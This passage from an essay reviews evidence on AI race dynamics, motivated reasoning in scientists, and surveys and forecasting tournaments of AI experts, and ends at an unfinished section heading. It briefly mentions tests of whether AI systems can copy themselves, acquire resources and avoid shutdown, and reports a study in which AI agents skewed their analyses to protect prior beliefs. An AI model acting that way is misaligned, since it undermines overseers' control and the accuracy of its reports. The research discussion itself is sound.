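*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams, like real developers, can give up a little safety or a lot. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

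A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own level of safety. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

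| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk of disaster can be very high even though nobody in the model makes a mistake. In all three rows, the risk is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one who is a full point ahead takes no risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge, though public knowledge is safer when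 both µ and enmity are low, as in the bottom row.

So correcting a developer's false idea of a rival's progress could increase the danger. This result applies to knowledge of capabilities, not to learning about the danger itself, because the model assumes every team already understands the danger perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. An inspector who checks whether a company is pacing will probably learn how far its work has got, so the inspection could make an agreement easier but also make a race more dangerous if the agreement broke down.

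Psychology could still matter in this model through enmity, which is a preference rather than a factual error but may well be increased by pride or fear. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent when µ is 2 and all capabilities are public. Having five teams instead of two also raises the risk under complete ignorance from 0 to 60 per cent when enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and mergers, which would reduce both enmity and the number of competitors.

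### Whether restraint on AI is a coordination problem

Some people who worry about AI risk deny that the failure to slow down is mainly a coordination problem. They think developers carry on because the rewards are large, and that this makes it easy for them to avoid thinking hard about risks that are diffuse, uncertain and perhaps distant. On this view, developers who saw the danger clearly would stop without waiting for anyone else.

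Whether they would depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the game above, one racer causes the whole loss, so a developer whose rival is already racing prevents nothing by pacing. Racing remains its best reply however large the loss. Now suppose each racer adds a separate expected loss of 3 to both developers. If the rival paces, pacing gives 4 and racing gives 2. If the rival races, pacing gives −3 and racing gives −4. Pacing is best in either case, so a developer who races has misjudged the danger. The real situation is probably between these two cases, since two advanced systems could fail separately or share the same flaw.

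Defenders of the coordination view can point to cases where nobody is in denial. Suppose either of two people can push a button that pays the pusher $1 million but has a 10 per cent chance of killing them both. Each push makes the next one 10 percentage points more dangerous, and both people know and agree on all of this. If each values survival at $6 million, pushing first is worth 0.9 × 7, or $6.3 million. A second push, at 20 per cent, isn't worth the risk to either of them, so the other person is left with 0.9 × 6, or $5.4 million. If they race to push and each has an even chance of being first, the race is worth $5.85 million to each. Both would prefer a pact not to push, which is worth $6 million to each, but either would gain by breaking it.

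If each person valued survival at more than $9 million, the first push would not be worth making. The main reason to push would then be fear that the other person was about to push.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, argues that AI development continues despite researchers' warnings because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, so the problem persists even when everyone understands the harm. Dasdan cites Jervis (1978) in support, but Jervis analysed the Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a Stag Hunt racing is not always the better choice. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether racing is always the better choice in AI development. In the worked game, it is only if the expected loss is below 1 or the developers believe that the loss is below 1.

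Coordination can also fail because of real uncertainty. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which people could invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay or how bad crossing it would be, investment collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what others would do. In the worked game, this doubt would lower p even if no one were biased.

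Honest disagreement about the danger can also start a race. Suppose the true loss is 2, and ten developers make unbiased estimates ranging from 0.5 to 3.5. The developer who estimates 0.5 will race, and the rest may then have to follow. When any member of a group can act alone, the least worried member may decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The people pushing hardest for fast progress would therefore tend to be less worried than others even if self-interest had no effect on their beliefs. If any one member could instead stop everyone, the most worried member might hold back useful technology for too long.

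In the worked game, even developers who ignore the danger would favor an enforceable limit, because their payoff is 4 if everyone paces and 2 if everyone races. They would agree to it without having their bias corrected. But this depends on every developer preferring a shared slower pace to a race. A developer who expects faster progress to bring enormous benefits would reject the limit even if its rivals were certain to comply.

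## Experiments on how scientists and other people judge evidence

The claims about research and about coordination both assume that people judge evidence less fairly when they care about the answer. Psychologists have mostly tested this with political questions, because it is easy to find people who want opposite answers. In a 2006 study, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students rate the strength of arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Although asked to be even-handed, the students rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They accepted those arguments fairly uncritically and argued against the others. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they favoured their own side's.

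In a meta-analysis, Hart and colleagues (2009) found that people moderately preferred information that agreed with their views (an odds ratio of 1.92, or 0.36 standard deviations). The preference was weaker among people who held their views with little conviction, and it reversed when information they disagreed with would help them do something they were trying to do. A tester whose job is to find faults in a model is in roughly that last position, so she may be less prone to this bias than someone deciding which safety research programme to believe in.

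### Findings that have not held up

Some of the more alarming findings in this field now look doubtful. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false political claim made some people believe it more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research as a whole doesn't justify the view that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. This matters for AI safety because if contrary results strengthened a researcher's belief, no number of them would change the researcher's mind.

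Tests have also given little support to the idea that skilled reasoners are more biased. McKenna and Dunning (2024) examined whether people with more statistical expertise use it selectively to reach the conclusions they prefer. In three studies, 2,799 people interpreted numerical data about gun control. In two of the studies, people read the data correctly more often when it suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning concluded that something other than selective use of expertise explained this bias.

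*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth went against their own positions. But on certain topics higher ability went with more motivated judgement, and more complex topics generally drew more motivated reasoning. If these patterns hold outside political news, motivated reasoning is likely to be a problem in debates about AI risk, which are very complex.

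### Separating wishes from expectations

As Little proved, wanting a claim to be true and starting from a different prior can lead to identical beliefs, so a preference for agreeable evidence is not necessarily a sign of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, raised a similar objection to research on how people form views about climate change. They concluded that the findings fit equally well with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Psychologists have since found better ways to distinguish motivated reasoning from such disagreement, though one useful experiment predates the paper.

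In 2002 Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task, in which people decide what they need to look at to test a rule. To test a rule that everyone with a certain trait dies young, people have to check whether anyone who lived to old age had the trait. Most people don't think of this, but those for whom the rule implied their own early death did far better than those it didn't threaten. The wish to reject the rule led them to look for counterexamples, which people can do but mostly don't when a claim is harmless or welcome. The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, since people may also have found the threatening rule harder to believe from the start.

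*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a piece of politically relevant research before they knew its results, and others judged it afterwards. The blind judgements served as a benchmark because they could not depend on whether the results were welcome. Celniker and Ditto also measured people's wishes separately from their existing beliefs, since someone may want stricter gun laws but doubt that they reduce crime. Wishes and beliefs each biased the judgements of people who knew the results, even after allowing for the other. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of partisans, but wishes and beliefs are so closely correlated that, if beliefs were measured imperfectly, some of their effect could be mistaken for an effect of wishes.

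Randomly assigning what people want to be true avoids that problem. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports two experiments that did this with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, a sham personality test put participants on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. People accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other, although the teams had not differed in prior knowledge.

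This is like drawing lots to decide who gets Anna's wish in the earlier example of Anna and Ben, so that people with and without the wish have the same priors on average. Being assigned to Team Spain is also no evidence about Nobel Prizes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a wish can change what people accept as true, even a trivial wish acquired minutes earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in AI safety, because most people know very little about Greek and Spanish Nobel Prizes and had little except the wish to go on, while an engineer with a full record of a model's test has a lot more.

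### Scientists as reviewers

Scientists can be biased when they review research, despite their training in judging methods. In 1977 Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. They also agreed little with one another.

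*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two similar experiments on political topics. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning psychologists rated it higher when it reported that the activists had greater well-being than other students, rather than less. In the other, Norwegian researchers assessed a made-up study of relations between majority and minority groups. They rated its design higher when the conclusion had left-liberal implications, although the design did not change.

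Scientists also apply different standards to claims they find incredible. Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that both graduate students in the sciences and practising scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about parapsychology judged research to be of higher quality when it agreed with their existing beliefs. Andreas Hergovich and colleagues (2010) reported a similar pattern among psychologists who rated study abstracts, some of them about astrology.

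Koehler argued that some of this might be defensible. Suppose a reviewer is certain that telepathy does not exist and thinks half of all laboratories are careful. A careful laboratory wrongly reports telepathy 5 per cent of the time, and a careless one 50 per cent. The chance that a laboratory is careful is then

after a report of telepathy: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

after a report of no telepathy: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

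The reviewer is right to trust the first laboratory less, but the result is evidence only about things she can't see, such as whether someone mishandled the data. It gives her no reason to mark down a method that the paper describes in full. Koehler found that the bias was larger in general verdicts on quality than in specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. We would expect roughly this pattern from a reasonable reviewer, but also from a biased one, because a general verdict leaves more room for interpretation.

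The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher whose model fails a test. If she had good reason to think the model was safe, she may reasonably suspect that the test is broken. She should still become less confident that the model is safe, because a working test would have given that result if the model were dangerous.

### When scientists analyse data

Scientists also have to decide when to stop looking for mistakes in their own work. Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied this with applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, who did a coding task in which they could make a simple error. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether the error would lead to an expected or a surprising result. Applicants were 20 per cent more likely to catch the error if the result was surprising.

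Suppose that 100 errors push results in the expected direction and 100 push them the other way. If researchers catch 50 of the first group and 60 of the second, 50 and 40 remain, so about 56 per cent of the surviving errors favour what the researchers expected. This imbalance is modest, but it would arise even if everyone wanted only the right answer. In a safety test, a team would tend to miss bugs that produce the verdict it expected, such as bugs that make a model look safe when the team expects it to pass.

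In a 2022 study, Breznau and his colleagues gave many teams of researchers the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau later studied 71 of the teams, whose 158 members had produced 1,253 estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and his colleagues had originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

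George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, doubted this because they had compared teams after adjusting for the statistical methods each team used. If researchers' opinions affect their results by affecting which methods they choose, that adjustment removes the effect the comparison was meant to detect. Similarly, comparing only testers who had chosen the same tests could not show whether wanting a launch affects safety verdicts.

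Borjas and Breznau therefore reanalysed the data without adjusting for methods, and divided the teams by their members' views on immigration. A positive estimate in this table means immigration increased support for social programmes. After the teams finished, other researchers in the study scored each team's methods without seeing its results.

| View of immigration laws | Teams | Average estimate | Average score for methods |
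|---|---|---|---|
| Should be more relaxed | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Should be tougher | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

These averages differ only slightly, but 11.9 per cent of the estimates from teams that favoured tougher laws were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent from teams that favoured looser ones. When Borjas and Breznau also adjusted for discipline, skills, experience and team size, the average gap between the two camps grew to 0.085. This is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

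About two-thirds of the gap seemed to come from five choices about method, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as a stock (the foreign-born share of the population) or a yearly flow. Only teams that favoured tougher laws used the combinations of choices that gave the lowest estimates, and only teams that favoured relaxed laws used those that gave the highest. However, Borjas and Breznau rated each combination by the average of the estimates it had produced. If only one camp used a combination, its rating was the average of that camp's own estimates, so part of the two-thirds follows automatically from the way they calculated the ratings.

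The pattern need not involve dishonesty. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop once they find an appealing result, because further analysis takes time. They report that the gap remained after they adjusted for how strongly the researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand. If the gap is real, this suggests that preferences mattered as well as expectations. But Borjas and Breznau did not assign the researchers' views at random, and they call their analysis exploratory.

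### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these figures but argued that the gap was an artefact. They traced it to what they called a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Those estimates went against the idea that researchers' views affect their results, and including them made the link statistically insignificant. The link also became insignificant when they constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates as in the 2022 study.

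*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with Auspurg and Brüderl, explains why the four teams had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams with others in the same disciplinary category. Borjas and Breznau defined the categories in a way that left each of the four teams alone in one, with no other team to be compared with.

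The link is barely visible without the adjustment for discipline, as Borjas and Breznau themselves said. They argued that the adjustment was justified because disciplines differ in their training and methods, and perhaps also in their politics. An adjustment can reveal a real effect. If the discipline with the most supporters of immigration also taught methods that gave lower estimates, the two influences could cancel out in the raw figures. Auspurg and Brüderl replied that such patterns are rare and, without a good theoretical reason to expect them, often a sign of a badly specified model. They didn't think Borjas and Breznau had given such a reason.

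Each side ran many alternative analyses, and they got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 combinations of their own specifications and, using a lenient test of significance, found an effect in 88 per cent. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant positive effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Running many analyses therefore does little to settle the dispute, because each side decided which choices to vary.

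In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. Their original paper had also reported similar results with two other ways of coding discipline. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they say suggests that these critics may be biased.

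That last charge doesn't answer the argument about the four teams. Critics may also choose studies that already look doubtful, in which case they would find many fragile ones even if they checked them without bias. The result appears to depend on how Borjas and Breznau classified four of the 71 teams, so it is fragile even if "error" is the wrong word for their classification. But an insignificant result doesn't show that researchers' views had no effect, since only nine teams favoured tougher laws and the estimates were imprecise. The study is best treated as a plausible account of how bias could enter research, with little evidence about how often it does.

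Both sides of the dispute could also overlook how small many of the differences were. Breznau and Borjas, in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, say that the average skew was small and that more than half of the models found no clear effect in either direction. After critics pointed out that the effects in the 2022 study were consistently small, its lead investigators conceded in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect size.

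Results in social science often hold up when someone else analyses the data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports a reanalysis of 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. When other researchers varied the analysis, 72 per cent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The median effect was 99 per cent of its original size. But the outcome depended partly on who did the reanalysis, with more experienced teams finding less robustness.

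### From these experiments to AI safety

None of the people in these experiments were AI safety researchers. The reviewer experiments come closest to what safety researchers do when they assess one another's work, and they strongly suggest that scientific training doesn't remove the bias. They are weaker evidence of how large the bias is in AI companies. A safety researcher may have more at stake than a reviewer of a paper on student activists, which could strengthen her wish for a particular result. But she may be able to rerun a test the same afternoon, which a journal reviewer usually can't do.

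Two of the designs would be easy to adapt to AI. Safety researchers could rate the quality of a test for dangerous abilities, some before learning whether the model had passed and some afterwards, as in Celniker and Ditto's studies. Or they could analyse test results with a planted bug that made the model look either safer or more dangerous, as in Ferman and Finamor's. If researchers at the company that built the model missed more of the bugs that made it look safer than outsiders did, that would be evidence of bias in the people whose judgement matters, though outsiders might simply have different expectations.

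Handing the analysis to AI systems would not necessarily remove the problem. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical data under different labels. In a medical task, the data came from 20,000 synthetic health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. The agents were most likely to conclude that it did when the exposure was labelled alcohol, less likely when it was labelled "exposure X", and least likely when it was labelled Covid-19 vaccination. This order matched how plausible they had judged each link before seeing the data. Yang found the same pattern in tasks about election fraud and military forecasts.

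Using a reasonable prior may well help an agent reach better answers, so these differences are not all mistakes. But some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods when the label changed, most clearly in the medical task. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning biased analysis that protects a prior, whether or not the agent has anything like a wish. When he defined the medical question more precisely and made it clearer which variables came after the exposure, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

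## Surveys and forecasting studies of AI experts

Most of the direct evidence on how AI experts judge risk comes from surveys and forecasting studies. These record what people believe but only occasionally how they came to believe it, so drawing conclusions about bias from them takes some care.

The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published the results of a fourth round, run in December 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

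In one question, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, while the average rose only slightly, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

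Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more, which he takes as a sign that the field "can't agree on anything". As odds, these are 1 to 99 and 1 to 3, a factor of 33 apart. By Herd's figures, two average scientists with opposite biases would differ by a factor of only about 5. If Herd's figures are roughly right, bias explains at most part of the spread.

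The survey is better evidence of what academics think than of what the people who decide on releases think. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) uses the academic majority to argue that worry about AI is not just something companies promote.

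The low response rate is a bigger problem. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the invitation. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 per cent who did so in the 2024 sample would correspond to about 34 per cent of everyone invited. Korzekwa and the others who ran the 2023 round found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were.

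### How the answers depend on the question

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2042. When asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why, though they think differences in the definitions and the way they posed the questions may contribute.

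*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, also reported this gap, with forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both dates have since moved closer to the present, but the choice of question still affects the forecasts far more than a year's progress in AI does.

The survey also varies how it asks for a date. Some researchers get a fixed number of years and estimate how likely the milestone is by then. Others get a fixed probability, such as 50 per cent, and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that answers from the researchers given fixed years implied later dates in both 2016 and 2022, although someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both questions.

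AI Impacts assigns these two versions at random, so the difference in answers must come from the wording. A reader who saw only the later dates might think those researchers were complacent, but they were answering a different question.

Estimates of extinction risk are steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends them partly by noting that answers were similar across four wordings. In the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording. Questions about concern give a very different picture from questions about probability, since a researcher can consistently put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and worry more about something else. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared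 with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and reworded it after readers objected. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid.

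Even a reliable estimate of risk doesn't show what a researcher would do about it. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more without preferring a slower pace. They may be avoiding the implications of their estimate, but they may also expect large benefits from AI or doubt that slowing down would make it safer.

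### Whether the sceptics just know less

Some experts might be unworried about AI risk because they haven't come across the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

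People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field found that beliefs clustered into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. He suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

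This is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Only about a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 per cent is three or four people. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The averages reported for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to be based on seven people. These people were both well-read in the subject and worried, and even a group that small could noticeably affect a correlation this weak.

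The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about AI safety might make people worried, or people who are already worried might be more likely to read about it. People who find the idea silly when they first hear it have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue instead that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

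Field's survey did test for a causal effect by randomly assigning participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, only 87 participants remained at that stage, split across four passages, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading one short passage also teaches people much less than they would learn by becoming familiar with a field.

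### Two months of argument

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of predicting world events unusually well, forecast the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

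One explanation was that the participants hadn't engaged seriously enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the "sceptical" ones were mostly superforecasters. They read background material, discussed it with the other side and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

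| Median estimate | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output or population stays extremely low for at least a million years. Neither group moved far towards the other, and their final odds still differed by a factor of about 200. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagree.

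Different expectations for the next few years weren't the main reason for the gap either. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, an independent tester such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer would close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap.

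Over a longer period they came much closer, as the last row of the table shows. That row covers a wider range of harms than the rows above, including large falls in population or in human well-being. The sceptics therefore weren't confident that AI would turn out well. They mostly thought that systems far beyond human ability would take longer to arrive, that fewer of them would develop goals dangerous to humanity, that killing everyone would remain hard, and that society would respond better. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, reports a similar division over how far and how fast AI could speed up its own development.

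The institute also traced the dispute to broader differences in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

### Who underestimated AI progress

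The tournament's forecasts about 2100 can't be tested yet, but some of its shorter-term ones can. The institute scored these in 2025 and found that the superforecasters and the AI experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

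The superforecasters' four misses count against their judgement on AI, but by less than four independent misses would. All four questions depended on how fast general AI systems would improve, so a forecaster who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong. A habit of expecting slow change would produce the same error, even in someone with no wish for AI to be weak. That habit works well on most political and economic questions, and many superforecasters presumably earned the title through it.

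By spring 2026, superforecasters, previously more cautious than experts, expected faster AI progress than experts did on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected models to reach that success rate on tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April.

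The public has generally expected the least progress, predicting less than the LEAP experts did in 71 per cent of forecasts, according to Portfolio. The experts predict much less than the heads of the leading AI companies, and the institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the company heads, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, have so far been closer to the truth than more detached observers, at least about what AI can do. This doesn't establish who is right about the danger, because a forecaster can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe.

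### Explaining the disagreement

Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference between professions. Suppose a thousand students read the same arguments and honestly estimate the risk, and the fifty most worried go into safety research. A survey will find safety researchers far more worried than other people, though none of the thousand has reasoned badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in 2023. The questions differed somewhat and AI had advanced in between, but people who attend such an event are plainly not typical.

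Different priors may explain why the students' estimates diverged in the first place, which selection does not. They also fit the adversarial collaboration well. If one person starts from the usual pace of change and another from the extinction of the mammoth, each can understand the other's whole argument and still barely change their estimate. A preference for assuming slow change might reflect long experience, or it might partly reflect how pleasant that assumption is to hold.

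The sceptics' thousand-year forecasts are some evidence against wishful thinking as the main explanation for their views. Someone who couldn't bear to think about an AI disaster would be unlikely to put the chance of severe harm at 30 per cent. But a disaster centuries away is easier to accept than one that might kill the forecaster's children, and it requires no one to act now. Bias can't be ruled out among the concerned participants either. They lowered their estimate from 25 to 20 per cent, so they weren't immovable, but most had careers or reputations tied to the problem.

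Real uncertainty must also play a large part, because experts disagree widely about questions that have little to do with catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or lower. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already existed, while 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the term is vague even with a definition supplied,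 but researchers who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists will also disagree about its effects.

Uncertainty and bias can coexist, since ambiguous evidence leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. The surveys measure how much room there is, but not how much motivated reasoning affects experts' answers.

The disagreement also doesn't show who is biased. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior, reason correctly and have common knowledge of each other's estimates can't go on disagreeing. If they do, they had different priors, or at least one of them is reasoning badly, or each suspects the other of reasoning badly. The theorem doesn't provide a way to tell which, so when one person says 20 per cent and another says 0.12 per cent, either or both could be wrong. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve this, because everyone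 may be biased in the same direction.

Asking people in advance how particular events would change their estimates, as the adversarial collaboration did, is more informative. Suppose a sceptic says in 2023 that her estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if a tester found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The tester then finds this, but she decides the test was poor and stays at 0.1. Her low prior can't explain that, because she had already allowed for it when she named the figure. She might have learned something else in the meantime, or found a real flaw in the test. But if most people on one side updated less than they had said they would, and only when the news was unwelcome, this would be much better evidence of bias than the original gap between the two groups.

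## Money, status and conformity in AI research and AI companies

Companies that sell AI pay many of the people who study its risks, and a small number of donors pay many of the others. Most of these researchers also work, and often live, among people who share their views. Any of this could bias their beliefs. But nobody can assign AI researchers to employers at random, so most of the evidence is observational, and explanations that don't involve bias often fit it just as well.

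### How a sponsor can affect results

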